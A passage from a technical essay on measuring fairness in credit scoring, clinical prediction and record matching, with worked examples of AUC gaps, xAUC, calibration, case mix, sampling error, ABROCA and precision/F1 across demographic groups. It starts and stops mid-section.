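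Exposure measures also depend on the order. They weight each position by the attention it gets and add up the weights for each group. Suppose attention is proportional to 1/rank, so second place gets half as much as first and tenth place gets a tenth as much. In the combined ranking of the two-group example, A's good borrowers are in places 1, 2, 10 and 11, and B's are in places 4 to 7.

| Group | Average rank of positives | Average attention to positives | Share of all attention |
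|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | .42 | 61% |
| B | 5.5 | .19 | 39% |

A's good borrowers get more than twice as much exposure as B's, although B's have the better average rank. The xAUC disparity of −.125 favours B. Both results are correct, because xAUC weights the whole list evenly, while exposure depends mainly on who is ranked near the top.

The result depends on how we assume users divide their attention. If they read the first seven entries equally carefully and then stop, B's good borrowers get twice as much attention as A's. A platform would need to measure how its own users read before relying on exposure. Exposure can also vary from one search to the next, and Vogel and colleagues describe some methods that balance it over several searches rather than within each one.

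Many fair-ranking methods require a certain share of places or exposure for each group, which suits a job site better than a record matcher. Moslemi and Milani explain that a ranking system is meant to give groups fair positions, while a matcher is meant to find every true match when the number of matches is unknown. A hospital searching for a patient's old records needs the right record near the top of that patient's list, as often for women as for men. A list with equal numbers of men and women would not help. AUC is also a poor measure of how often the right record is near the top, because most of the pairs it counts compare a true match for one patient with a false match for another, and staff reviewing one patient's records never have to choose between the two.

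## How base rates and case mix create gaps in a well-calibrated score

A score can be calibrated within groups and use all the available information, yet still produce an AUC gap and an xAUC disparity. In a new example, a bank has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B. The only useful fact it knows about each applicant is whether they have held the same job for two years. In both groups, 80% of people with a steady job would repay and 20% of the others would, so the bank gives them scores of .80 and .20. Half of group A and a fifth of group B have a steady job.

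| Calibrated example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of .80: would repay, would default | 400, 100 | 160, 40 |
| Score of .20: would repay, would default | 100, 400 | 160, 640 |
| Base rate | .50 | .32 |
| TPR at a threshold of .50 | .80 | .50 |
| FPR at a threshold of .50 | .20 | .06 |

With only two scores, the ROC curve consists of two straight lines that meet at one point, and the area under it is

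AUC = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2.

The same formula gives an xAUC if the TPR comes from one group and the FPR from the other.

| | Negatives of A | Negatives of B |
|---|---|---|
| Positives of A | .80 | .87 |
| Positives of B | .65 | .72 |

The AUC gap is .08 and the xAUC disparity is .22, about as large as the disparity Kallus and Zhou found in the COMPAS data. Yet a score of .80 corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in both groups, and knowing an applicant's group would not improve any prediction.

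Real models can show the same pattern. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, the average predicted risk matched the observed rate almost exactly for both Black and white patients. The AUC was .712 for Black patients and .689 for white patients, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

### Separating the base rate from the case mix

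A change in the base rate alone cannot change an AUC, because AUC compares a random positive with a random negative, however many there are of each. Suppose group D has the same TPR and FPR as group A but a base rate of .32. All four AUCs between A and D are then .80. But the score is not calibrated for D, because only 65% of D's members with a score of .80 would repay, and only 11% of those with a score of .20.

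If the bank corrects D's scores to .65 and .11, the order within D does not change, so its AUC is still .80. But A's positives now outscore D's negatives 96% of the time, while D's positives outscore A's negatives 64% of the time, so calibrating the score has created an xAUC disparity of .32.

Within-group AUCs also differ because of case mix, medical statisticians' term for how varied the patients in a study are. A model can easily rank a healthy 30-year-old below a frail 85-year-old, but ranking two 60-year-olds is much harder. Suppose a group has the same base rate as group A, .50, but half its members score .50, a quarter score .80 and a quarter score .20. If these scores are calibrated, the group's AUC is .725, compared with .80 for group A. Group B is also less varied than group A. Because 80% of its applicants have the same score, half of its positive-negative pairs are ties, compared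 with 32% in group A.

For a calibrated score, the distribution of scores determines the AUC completely. If S and S′ are the scores of two random members of a group with base rate p,

AUC = average of [S × (1 − S′) × w] / [p × (1 − p)],

where w is 1 if S is higher than S′, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. Baker and colleagues' claim that AUCs are comparable between datasets therefore holds when only base rates differ, but not when case mix does.

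Baranovski suggests giving thresholds the same weights for every group, based on the score distribution of both groups combined. In the calibrated example, this leaves the AUCs at .80 and .72, because only one threshold separates anyone. Common weights make the comparison more consistent, but they cannot remove a difference in case mix.

### Measuring the effect of case mix

Medical researchers face this problem whenever they test a model on new patients. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated it with a single risk factor. When they applied a model to patients among whom the factor varied 25% less but had the same effect, the AUC (which they call the c-statistic) fell from .92 to .88. In another simulation, where the factor varied 50% more but had a weaker effect, the AUC stayed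 at .92 even though the model overestimated high risks and underestimated low ones.

They separated these cases with a model-based AUC, the AUC expected if every predicted risk were correct. To calculate it, a researcher draws an imaginary outcome for each patient, using the predicted risk as the probability, and computes the AUC from those outcomes. Averaging over at least 100 repetitions gives a stable result. In the first simulation, the model-based AUC was about .88, which matched the observed AUC, so case mix explained the fall. In the second, it was .96, well above the observed .92.

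Nieboer and colleagues fitted a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury, with an AUC of .71, and tested it in 14 other studies. In two of them the AUC fell by a similar amount, to .68 and .69, but for different reasons. The patients in the first study were more alike, and the model-based AUC was .69. In the second, the model's predictions did not hold, and the model-based AUC was .74.

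The model-based AUC uses no real outcomes, so only the patients' characteristics can change it. van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, then adjust the predictions to the new patients' outcomes and repeat the calculation. Their model of death after brain injury had a model-based AUC of .85 in the European hospitals where they fitted it. This fell to .83 for patients elsewhere, whose characteristics differed, and to .78 after the adjustment. Case mix therefore accounted for .02 of the .07 fall.

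An auditor can make the same comparison between demographic groups, but the effect of case mix will not always be obvious. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, a review of models that predict heart disease, found that AUCs tended to be higher in studies where age and cholesterol varied more. Among women, studies with the most varied participants had the highest AUCs, but there was no such trend among men.

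### Inframarginality

In the calibrated example, a bank with a threshold of .50 holds everybody to the same standard. It lends to anyone with an 80% chance of repaying and refuses anyone with a 20% chance. To find out whether a bank demands more from one group, an investigator would look at the margin, meaning the applicants it only just accepts or rejects. TPR, FPR and AUC also include applicants far from the margin, so they depend on how many clearly safe and clearly risky applicants each group has. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

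*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that differences in error rates reflect the groups' risk distributions more than the quality of decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted a model of rearrest for violence to the COMPAS data, in which police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants. The AUCs were nearly equal, at .76 and .75, but at a threshold of 25% the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants.

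They then made the scores of Black defendants less informative by merging low-risk and high-risk people into one group and giving everyone in it the group's average risk. The FPRs became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to .57. A court using those scores would have equal FPRs because the scores contained almost no information about which Black defendants were dangerous.

Separate risk thresholds of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants could also equalize the FPRs. (The paper swaps these two figures, as its discussion of who faces the stricter threshold shows.) A court would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk.

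Corbett-Davies and Goel expect AUCs to differ between groups for the same reason, but consider AUC a reasonable, if imperfect, measure of how well a score predicts overall because it adjusts for base rates. That view is fair for within-group AUC but does not extend to xAUC, as the correction of group D's scores shows.

### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates and equal xAUCs

A short calculation shows why Kleinberg and colleagues found that calibration rarely allows equal average scores for both groups' positives and for both groups' negatives. Suppose the positives average y in both groups and the negatives average x. If the score is calibrated, the average over a whole group equals its base rate p, so

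p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, and therefore x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p).

The left side of the second equation is the same for both groups, but the right side differs if their base rates differ. The only exception is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. In the calibrated example, the average score for positives is .68 in group A and .50 in group B, and the average for negatives is .32 in group A and .24 in group B.

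*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) extends this to whole distributions. It proves that when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can have at most one of three properties: demographic parity at every threshold, equalized odds at every threshold, or the same meaning in both groups.

They also prove that a system can pass any finite list of fairness criteria and still fail another if the groups' data differ at all, even when their base rates are equal.

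Equal xAUCs are a weaker requirement than equalized odds at every threshold, and a bank can achieve both equal xAUCs and calibration by discarding information. Suppose it ignores job histories in group B and gives everyone there a score of .32, the group's base rate. The score is still calibrated, and both xAUCs are now .80. But at a threshold of .50, the bank rejects everyone in group B, including the 160 good borrowers it approved before.

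Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same objection to relying on calibration. If Black applicants lived mostly in postcodes with high default rates, but defaulted as often as white applicants within each postcode, a bank that wanted to exclude them could score people by postcode alone and the score would still be calibrated. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. In the version where everyone in group B gets a score of .32, the within-group AUC reveals the problem by falling from .72 to .50. In the lending example, the bank causes the harm by choosing which data to use. This complicates Smola and Smola's claim that unfairness originates in the data, not the algorithm, although groups with identical data would pass every test.

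A calibrated score can also have equal within-group AUCs but very unequal xAUCs. If 80% of one group and 20% of another score .80, and everyone else scores .20, both AUCs are .72, but the xAUCs are .94 and .50. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) cites an earlier proof that calibration does not guarantee equal ranking accuracy across groups.

Whether such a disparity is unfair depends on what the bank owes its applicants. Kallus and Zhou warn that calling it unfair when base rates differ requires an assumption they call equipoise. Under this assumption, good borrowers in each group should face the same risk of ranking below a defaulter from the other group, regardless of how common good borrowers are in their own group. Someone who thinks a score should only reflect each person's chance of repaying would reject this assumption.

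### When the best possible model performs unequally

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness, even when the data represent the population well and the model predicts as accurately as the data allow. They use causal diagrams to describe how groups can differ, beginning with four simple cases.

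| Case | What differs between groups | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each set of features is | The chance of a positive, given the features |
| Outcome shift | The chance of a positive, given the features | How common each set of features is |
| Label shift | The base rate | The features of positives and of negatives |
| Presentation shift | The features of positives or of negatives | The base rate |

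In all of these cases, even the best possible predictor can still perform unequally across groups on some metrics. The calibrated example illustrates covariate shift, while groups A and D illustrate label shift. A model that ignores group membership gives A and D equal error rates, but the same score corresponds to a different probability of a positive outcome in each group. A model that uses group membership can correct this, but its error rates are then no longer equal.

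Pfohl and colleagues test whether a known difference between groups explains a gap by reweighting the whole population to resemble one group, then comparing performance in the reweighted population with performance in that group. In the calibrated example, an auditor would weight people without a steady job up to 80% of the population, their share of group B. The reweighted population's AUC is .72, the same as group B's, so job histories explain the whole gap. An auditor can also reweight by score to test whether a score means the same thing in every group.

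Simulations of each case largely agreed with the theory. Pfohl and colleagues then used US census survey data to compare racial and ethnic groups on two prediction tasks. When they predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, the features explained much of the difference in performance between groups, and adding race to the model helped only a little. When they predicted who had public health insurance, the features generally did not explain the differences, and adding race improved predictions for nearly every group.

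A bad model that ignores group membership can pass this method's test under covariate shift. Suppose a model predicts poorly for people with irregular incomes, who are more common in one group. Reweighting by income will explain the gap between groups, even though a better model might remove it. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using the method alongside ordinary comparisons between groups.

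### A gap that favoured Black patients

Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, studied a model that predicts which surgical patients will keep using opioids. Its AUC was .93 for Black patients and .86 for white patients. This surprised the researchers because Black patients made up less than 5% of the data. A larger share of the Black patients were at very high or very low risk, which made them easier to rank.

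They matched each Black patient in the test data with one or two similar white patients. The AUC for the matched white patients was .88 or .89, which was no longer statistically significantly different from the AUC for Black patients. But matching removed only about a third to a half of the gap, and leaving out so many white patients made significance harder to reach. The result supports case mix as a partial explanation for the gap.

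Ladhania and colleagues suspect that the case mix reflects earlier unfairness, such as unequal access to care. If so, a higher AUC could be a symptom of disadvantage. They argue that patients would be better off in a group with uniformly low risk, even though a model would rank them less accurately. Matching cannot confirm this, because it shows that patients' characteristics matter but not what caused those characteristics.

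### When the data are at fault

Case mix depends on both who applies and what the bank knows about them. In the calibrated example, 800 of group B's applicants share a score of .20, and 160 of them would repay. Suppose the bank obtains their rent records and learns that 200 of the 800 have a 65% chance of repaying and the other 600 have a 5% chance. The new scores are also calibrated, but they raise group B's AUC from .72 to .89. This more than closes the gap, even though reweighting by job history had accounted for all of it.

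Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, turn this point into a method. They divide a difference in error rates between groups into three parts:

- **Noise** is the error that remains even for the best model with the available features. Only new variables can reduce it.
- **Bias**, in the statistical sense, is the error from a model too simple to fit a group's pattern. A more flexible model can reduce it.
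- **Variance** is the error from training on a limited sample. More cases can reduce it.

"Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?" (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) proves that if the noise differs between groups, no model can equalize their error rates without more information or worse predictions for somebody. Noise is hard to measure directly, so the paper recommends training on samples of increasing size and plotting each group's errors. If one group's errors are still falling, the developer should collect more cases. If they have levelled off well above the other group's, the developer should look for groups of similar people whose outcomes the model cannot explain, and find out what other information would distinguish them.

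Wrong labels are harder to detect. Suppose group B's applicants are exactly like group A's, but the bank wrongly records a quarter of B's good borrowers as defaulters because it loses track of cash payments. A model that can tell the groups apart will give B's applicants scores of .60 and .15 instead of .80 and .20. These scores are calibrated to the bank's records, which give B an AUC of .74. The model-based AUC is also .74, so an auditor might conclude that B is harder to predict, even though both groups have an AUC of .80 with correct labels.

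A similar doubt applies to the opioid study, which identifies continued use from filled prescriptions. Ladhania and colleagues cite evidence that Black patients have less access to opioids. Corbett-Davies and Goel also acknowledge that rearrest only approximates reoffending.

Outcomes may also be missing for some people, as when a bank learns who repays only among the people it lends to. Pfohl and colleagues show that if inclusion in the data depends both on the outcome and on a person's features or group, even a model that fits the data perfectly may be wrong about people left out of the data, and no one can detect the error from the observed data alone.

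### What an explained gap still means

Even if case mix fully explains a gap, the errors still harm people. In the calibrated example, the bank refuses half of group B's good borrowers and only a fifth of group A's. Corbett-Davies and Goel think it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for accurately identifying existing patterns. Their argument is a good reason not to distort the score, but it doesn't help the borrowers who are refused. Pfohl and colleagues add that fairness depends on how a policy affects people, and that even an accurate model can make disparities worse. The bank could respond by buying rent records or offering small trial loans, without misstating anyone's chance of repaying.

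The right response to a gap depends on its cause, and identifying each cause takes different evidence. Evidence of wrong labels or missing outcomes usually has to come from outside the data used to build the score.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Different case mix | Matching or reweighting removes the gap, and each group's AUC is close to its model-based AUC |
| A model that fits one group badly | The group's AUC is well below its model-based AUC, or rises when the group has its own model |
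| Too few training cases | The group's errors keep falling as the training sample grows |
| Uninformative features | New variables improve predictions more for that group than for others |
| Biased labels | An independent check finds more wrong labels in one group |
| Missing outcomes | The results change after the bank lends to a random sample of people it would normally refuse |

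## How much an AUC gap can vary by chance in small groups

Before looking for the cause of a gap, an auditor should check whether chance could have produced it. Each group's AUC is calculated from a sample of people, and a different sample would give a different value. Even if a score ranks two groups equally well, their measured AUCs will almost never be exactly equal. According to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, researchers in the 1980s often compared AUCs with significance tests, but this became less common after AUC became popular as a replacement for accuracy.

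### The standard error of an AUC

Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error of an AUC of θ, based on m positives and n negatives:

SE = √{[θ(1 − θ) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (m × n)}.

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore a random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. Both can be estimated from the AUC (θ) alone, using Q₁ = θ / (2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ² / (1 + θ). These formulas assume that scores follow exponential distributions, but Hanley and McNeil found that other common distributions gave similar standard errors.

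Suppose a bank's score has an AUC of .80 in a group with 20 good borrowers and 180 defaulters. Then Q₁ is .667, Q₂ is .711 and the standard error is √(13.40 / 3,600) = .061. The standard error would be only .007 if the group's 3,600 positive-negative pairs were independent. But each good borrower appears in 180 pairs, so one person with an unusual score can change the outcome of many of them.

| Positives | Negatives | Standard error at an AUC of .80 |
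|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | .061 |
| 20 | 18,000 | .060 |
| 100 | 100 | .031 |
| 400 | 3,600 | .014 |

Adding thousands of defaulters barely reduces the standard error, because there are still only 20 good borrowers. If the first group's 200 people were split evenly between good borrowers and defaulters, its standard error would be about half as large.

For two groups with no members in common, the standard error of the AUC gap is the square root of the sum of the two AUCs' squared standard errors. If the bank compares the first group in the table with the last, the standard error is √(.061² + .014²) = .063, and the 95% interval for the gap is about ±.12. The smaller group accounts for nearly all of that width. If both cross-group AUCs are .80, the interval for the xAUC disparity is also about ±.12.

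Hanley and McNeil also calculated that a study needs 463 positives and 463 negatives in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of .80 and .85, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Finding no significant gap in a smaller audit does not show that the AUCs are equal. To show that they are close enough, the auditor needs the whole confidence interval for the gap to lie within the limit they will tolerate. If that limit is .05 and the observed gap is exactly zero, the bank's smaller group would need about 160 good borrowers and 1,440 defaulters, eight times as many as it has.

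The formula works less well for AUCs close to 1, which are common in record matching. With 20 positives and 180 negatives, it gives an AUC of .99 a 95% interval of .96 to 1.02, although no AUC can exceed 1. The true sampling distribution has a longer tail on the low side.

### DeLong intervals and the bootstrap

In 1988, Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published a method that uses the scores themselves instead of assuming a shape for their distribution. For each positive, the auditor calculates the share of negatives that score lower. For each negative, the auditor calculates the share of positives that score higher. The more these shares vary from person to person, the less certain the AUC:

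SE² = (variance of the positives' shares) / m + (variance of the negatives' shares) / n.

In group B of the two-group example, every good borrower outscores three of the four defaulters, so the good borrowers' shares do not vary. The share of good borrowers who outscore each defaulter is 0 for the defaulter who scored .85 and 1 for the other three. The variance of these four shares is .25, which gives a standard error of √(.25 / 4) = .25. In group A the standard error is .20. The AUC gap is therefore zero, plus or minus .63. Eight people per group are too few for the method to be reliable, and clearly too few to show that the bank's score works equally well for both groups.

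DeLong's method covers only the full AUC. The bootstrap also works for a partial AUC, an xAUC or the TPR at one threshold. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from each group, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor then recalculates the gap and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. The bootstrap can only reuse people in the data, so the interval can be badly wrong when a group has very few positives.

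### Why ABROCA is above zero when groups do not differ

Random variation is about as likely to make an AUC gap positive as negative. But ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, counts every difference as positive, so random differences add up instead of cancelling.

In *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Conrad Borchers and Ryan Baker measured this effect. They simulated two equal-sized groups, each with a true AUC of .80, and calculated ABROCA 1,000 times at each sample size. The true ABROCA was zero, but the median was .08 with 100 test cases, .04 with 500 and .03 with 1,000. With 100 cases, even the bottom of the 95% range was .03. A bootstrap would not reveal the problem, because an interval for ABROCA never extends below zero.

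ABROCA values were higher and more variable when 90% of the cases came from one group or had the same outcome, and they were highest and most variable when both were true. ABROCA adds information beyond the AUC gap only when the two groups' ROC curves cross, but curves with similar areas are the most likely to cross by chance.

Dropping the sign of an AUC gap tends to overstate its true size, and so does subtracting the lowest of several AUCs from the highest. If five groups have the same true AUC and each estimate has a standard error of .03, the highest estimate will exceed the lowest by .07 on average.

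In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers (2025) looked for a standard distribution that auditors could use to decide how large an ABROCA must be to count as evidence. None fit, and even the closest, the Weibull distribution, was inaccurate at the extremes. He proposes a randomization test instead. The auditor shuffles the group labels many times and calculates ABROCA after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a larger ABROCA than the real groups did.

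With 1,000 test cases, this test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when the true AUCs were at least .10 apart. Detecting a difference of .05 often took well over 2,000 cases, and power was still low at 2,000 when the groups or outcomes were unbalanced. Many education studies have fewer cases than that, especially for minority students. Testing the AUC gap also takes large samples. Hanley and McNeil calculated that distinguishing an AUC of .75 from one of .80 takes 2,260 cases across the two groups.

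Borchers simulated only differences in overall AUC. He did not test how well ABROCA detects ROC curves that cross but have equal areas under them, and detecting such curves is the main reason to use it.

### Counting positives instead of patients

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an audit procedure for clinical risk models on simulated patients so that they would know which disparities were real. They generated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and compared groups on 15 characteristics. Their main measure was the equalized-odds difference, the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap.

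Only positives affect a TPR, so they treat the number of positives in the smallest group, m, as the effective sample size. The smallest gap that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting is then about

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / m),

where p is a reference rate that they set at .30. These are some of their results, averaged over the 16 diseases.

| Characteristic | Largest gap | Positives in smallest group | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
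|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | .509 | 39 | .29 | 16 |
| Race | .274 | 9 | .60 | 11 |
| Food security | .185 | 123 | .16 | 16 |
| Age | .113 | 30 | .33 | 0 |
| Sex | .034 | 149 | .15 | 0 |

The race gap was larger than the food-security gap but was significant less often, because the smallest racial group had only nine positives. The age gap was never significant, but it was only about a third of the smallest detectable gap, so the audit would probably have missed a real gap of that size. Roy and colleagues conclude that such an audit can't distinguish between having no disparity and having too few patients to find one.

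For 12 of the 15 characteristics, the observed gap was smaller than the formula's minimum detectable gap. Seven of those 12 gaps were still significant in all 16 diseases, so the formula is only a rough guide. It treats both groups as if they were as small as the smallest group.

The largest gap Roy and colleagues reported, .70, was between groups defined by both race and insurance, and they did not test it. There were 14 such groups, and the smallest had three positives on average. Some of the gap was probably real, because the simulation built in a disparity by insurance, but the largest difference among 14 groups would be large by chance alone if some had that few positives.

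These tests concern error rates, but AUC gaps also vary by chance. In the simulated diabetes data, the AUCs for men and women differed by an average of .023 over three runs, with a standard deviation of .027, even though the simulation included no disparity by sex.

### Wrong and missing group labels

A larger sample does not help if the group labels are wrong. Wu and colleagues give two common reasons for errors: people may hide their group in a survey because they fear discrimination, and some datasets contain labels that a model predicted from a photograph.

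Random errors in group labels mix the groups and make them look more alike. If two groups have the same size and base rate, their AUCs differ by .10, and 20% of the labels in each are wrong, the measured gap will be about .06. In general, an error rate of e multiplies both the AUC gap and the xAUC disparity by 1 − 2e. The effect is larger for small groups. If a tenth of the population belongs to group B and a tenth of all labels are wrong, half of the people recorded in group B really belong to group A. Errors that depend on a person's score or outcome could also make a gap look larger than it is.

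Wrong labels also weaken methods that train a model to be fair. When Wu and colleagues used the minimax method on the census data, the largest difference between a group-level AUC and the pooled AUC grew with the share of wrong labels. A fairness method for deepfake detection also got worse as that share grew.

They also prove a limit on the effect of mislabelling people's groups. If no group-level AUC exceeds the pooled AUC under the recorded labels, none can exceed it under the true labels by more than the statistical distance between the recorded and true groups. With random errors, this distance is at most the share of positive-negative pairs that include a mislabelled person. If 5% of the people recorded in each group belong to the other, that share is 1 − .95² = .0975. The limit is therefore almost .10, which is larger than most of the gaps that auditors dispute.

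An auditor who leaves out everyone without a recorded group has a smaller sample, which may also be unrepresentative if people who decline to state their race differ from those who answer. Some training methods don't need group labels, but Wu and colleagues note that these are often less effective than methods that use labels.

### Pairs that share a record

The standard errors above all assume that the cases are independent, but in record matching they are not. In the earlier example of two databases of 1,000 people, the minority has 359,800 false pairs under the either-record rule, but every pair includes at least one of the same 400 minority records. If one woman has a very common name, her record may receive high scores in dozens of false pairs.

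Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, point out that researchers often overlook this dependence and the difficulty of estimating very low error rates. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026), a study of biometric matching, warns that a bootstrap that draws pairs one at a time can understate the uncertainty. Drawing people and keeping their pairs is more cautious. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), a face-recognition study, does this 2,000 times and resets the threshold each time, so its intervals also include uncertainty in the threshold.

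Easy benchmarks make the problem worse because when a matcher makes hardly any errors, each one has a large effect on the comparison between groups. Papadakis, Christen and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Re-evaluation of Benchmark Datasets for (Deep) Learning-Based Matching Algorithms*, examined 13 popular datasets and found most of them too easy to test modern matchers properly. Matchers also do worse on entities they have not seen before, but training and test sets often share many entities, so a confidence interval calculated from the test set does not account for this drop.

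### A TPR gap that rests on one restaurant

Fodors-Zagat is a benchmark of restaurant listings from two guides. According to cleanzr's *Package 'restaurant'*, it contains 533 Fodors records and 331 Zagat records, which make 176,423 possible pairs. But the test set in Moslemi and Milani's study of score bias has only 190 pairs, and 22 of them (11.58%) are true matches. The minority group consists of pairs in which at least one restaurant is listed as "Asian".

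The matchers DeepMatch and HierGAT both have a reported TPR gap of 5.3 percentage points at a threshold of .50 and 15.8 points at .95. When 22 matches are divided between two groups, a gap of 5.3 points is possible only if one group has 19 and the other has three. The gaps are then 1/19 and 3/19.

| Threshold | Matches found in the group of 19 | Matches found in the group of 3 | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
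| .50 | 18 | 3 | 5.3 points |
| .95 | 16 | 3 | 15.8 points |

The same gaps would arise if a matcher found none of the three and only one or three of the 19, but neither matcher is likely to be that bad. The smaller group is presumably the Asian restaurants, so both gaps probably favour the minority.

The first gap therefore comes from one missed match and the second from three. If a matcher missed three of the 22 matches at random, all three would fall in the larger group 63% of the time, so the 15.8-point gap is no evidence of bias. If the single match missed at .50 had been in the smaller group, the gap would have been 33 points instead of 5.3.

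A bootstrap within the smaller group would give a TPR of 100% every time, because all three of the group's matches were found and every resample would draw only from those three. The exact 95% binomial interval for three successes in three trials is 29% to 100%.

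## Precision, F1 and error rates at a chosen threshold

The TPR gaps in the restaurant data change with the threshold, and so do the gaps in precision and F1. These measures describe a system's decisions at one threshold, and which measure matters depends on the person. A borrower who would repay cares about the TPR, a lender also needs the precision, and an airline passenger who is not on a no-fly list cares about the FPR. AUC provides none of these rates, because it compares the scores of a random positive and a random negative instead of measuring decisions at a threshold.

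### How the threshold changes the verdict

In the two-group example, the AUC gap is zero, but the groups' ROC curves cross, so the better-served group depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | Precision, group A | Precision, group B | F1, group A | F1, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .88 | 1.00 | undefined | .67 | 0 |
| .62 | 1.00 | .80 | .67 | .89 |
| .42 | .67 | .80 | .80 | .89 |

F1 is .67 higher for group A at a threshold of .88, but .22 higher for group B at .62 and .09 higher for B at .42. At .62, precision is higher for A because both of the bank's loans in that group are good, but F1 is higher for B because the bank misses half of A's good borrowers. At .88, the bank lends to nobody in group B, so precision is undefined for that group. F1 is still defined because it can be written as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

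Comparing two models at one threshold each can also mislead. *Reranking Individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) applied several bias-reduction methods to the census data, where 23.9% of people are positives. One method gave a positive decision to 0.5% of people and another to 39.3%, so comparing their accuracy means comparing two distant points on a ROC curve. Fairness gaps have the same problem, since a model that approves almost nobody has a TPR near zero in every group and therefore a small TPR gap. An auditor can avoid this by setting thresholds so that every model approves the same share of people.

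### How base rates change precision and F1

TPR and FPR each describe positives or negatives alone. Precision mixes the two, so it also depends on the base rate p:

precision = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR].

Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, and a system has a TPR of .80 and an FPR of .10 in both.

| | Base rate of 50% | Base rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 80 |
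| False positives | 50 | 90 |
| Precision | .89 | .47 |
| F1 | .84 | .59 |

If the TPRs and FPRs also match at every other threshold, the ROC curves are identical and the AUC gap, the xAUC disparity and ABROCA are all zero. But one in nine positive decisions is wrong in the first group, compared with more than half in the second.

Whether this is unfair depends on how people use the decisions. If a positive decision is a fraud alert, an innocent person in either group has a 10% chance of triggering one. But an investigator who trusts every alert equally will be wrong much more often about people in the second group. The precision gap also shows that the scores cannot be calibrated in both groups, which the AUCs do not reveal.

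F1 can differ between groups even when a system is useless, because it depends on the share of pairs that are matches. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) published 755,540 labelled pairs of records from sanctions lists and similar sources, of which 76.9% are matches. A program that answered "match" every time would have an F1 of .87. The rule-based matcher that the data's publisher had been using scored .91, only about .04 higher.

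The same program would also appear to treat people better than organisations. About 71% of the pairs of people are matches, compared with 51% of the pairs of organisations, so answering "match" every time gives an F1 of .83 for people and .67 for organisations. The program's TPR (1.00), FPR (1.00) and AUC (.50) are the same for both groups.

### When true matches are rare

In most record matching, very few pairs are true matches. Suppose a matcher finds 80% of the true matches in each of two groups, and each group has one true match per 1,000 pairs. If the false positive rate is .1% in the first group and .2% in the second, precision is .44 in the first and .29 in the second. The extra false matches can lower the second group's AUC by at most .001, because they are only a thousandth of its negatives. An auditor who compared AUCs would almost certainly miss the difference in precision, though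 a hospital that merged the matched records would notice it.

The base rate also depends on how the software selects pairs. Most matching systems begin with blocking, a quick step that discards pairs of records with little in common. Blocking is why matches are so common in the sanctions data. If it leaves more lookalike non-matches in one group than another, that group's precision will be lower even if the matcher's TPR and FPR are the same for both.

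Blocking can also discard true matches. Moslemi found in *Fairness in Entity Matching and Blocking* that common blocking methods do this unevenly across groups and that the disparities grow in the matching step. A discarded match never gets a score, so it does not affect the matcher's AUC. To include it in the TPR, an auditor has to divide by all true matches, including those that blocking removed.

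### Which measures revealed unfair matching

Shahbazi and colleagues tested 13 matchers (one based on rules, seven that use conventional machine learning and five neural networks) on six standard benchmarks and two datasets of their own. They treated pairs that scored above .5 as matches, except in a dataset of cricketers, where the threshold was .9. They called a matcher unfair to a group if its result for that group was more than 20 percentage points worse than its overall result.

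They compared 11 fairness measures, though only seven are distinct when the auditor subtracts one rate from another. For example, a gap in TPR is always the same size as the gap in the share of true matches missed. Gaps in precision and TPR revealed unfairness most often. Accuracy and FPR revealed less, because a matcher that never finds a match scores well on both when nearly all pairs are non-matches. The audit tool described in *FairEM360* (2024) also recommends precision and TPR when matches are rare.

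In the cricket data, where 96.5% of the pairs were matches, the most useful measures were the false positive rate (FPR) and the share of rejected pairs that were non-matches. Demographic parity sometimes gave false alarms. For example, one matcher appeared unfair to French pop songs because it found fewer matches among them, but there were no true matches among those songs.

One dataset that Shahbazi and colleagues built contains the names of computer scientists at universities in China and Germany. The matchers had to link each name to a copy of it with random typing errors.

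| Matcher | TPR, China | TPR, Germany | Precision, China | Precision, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
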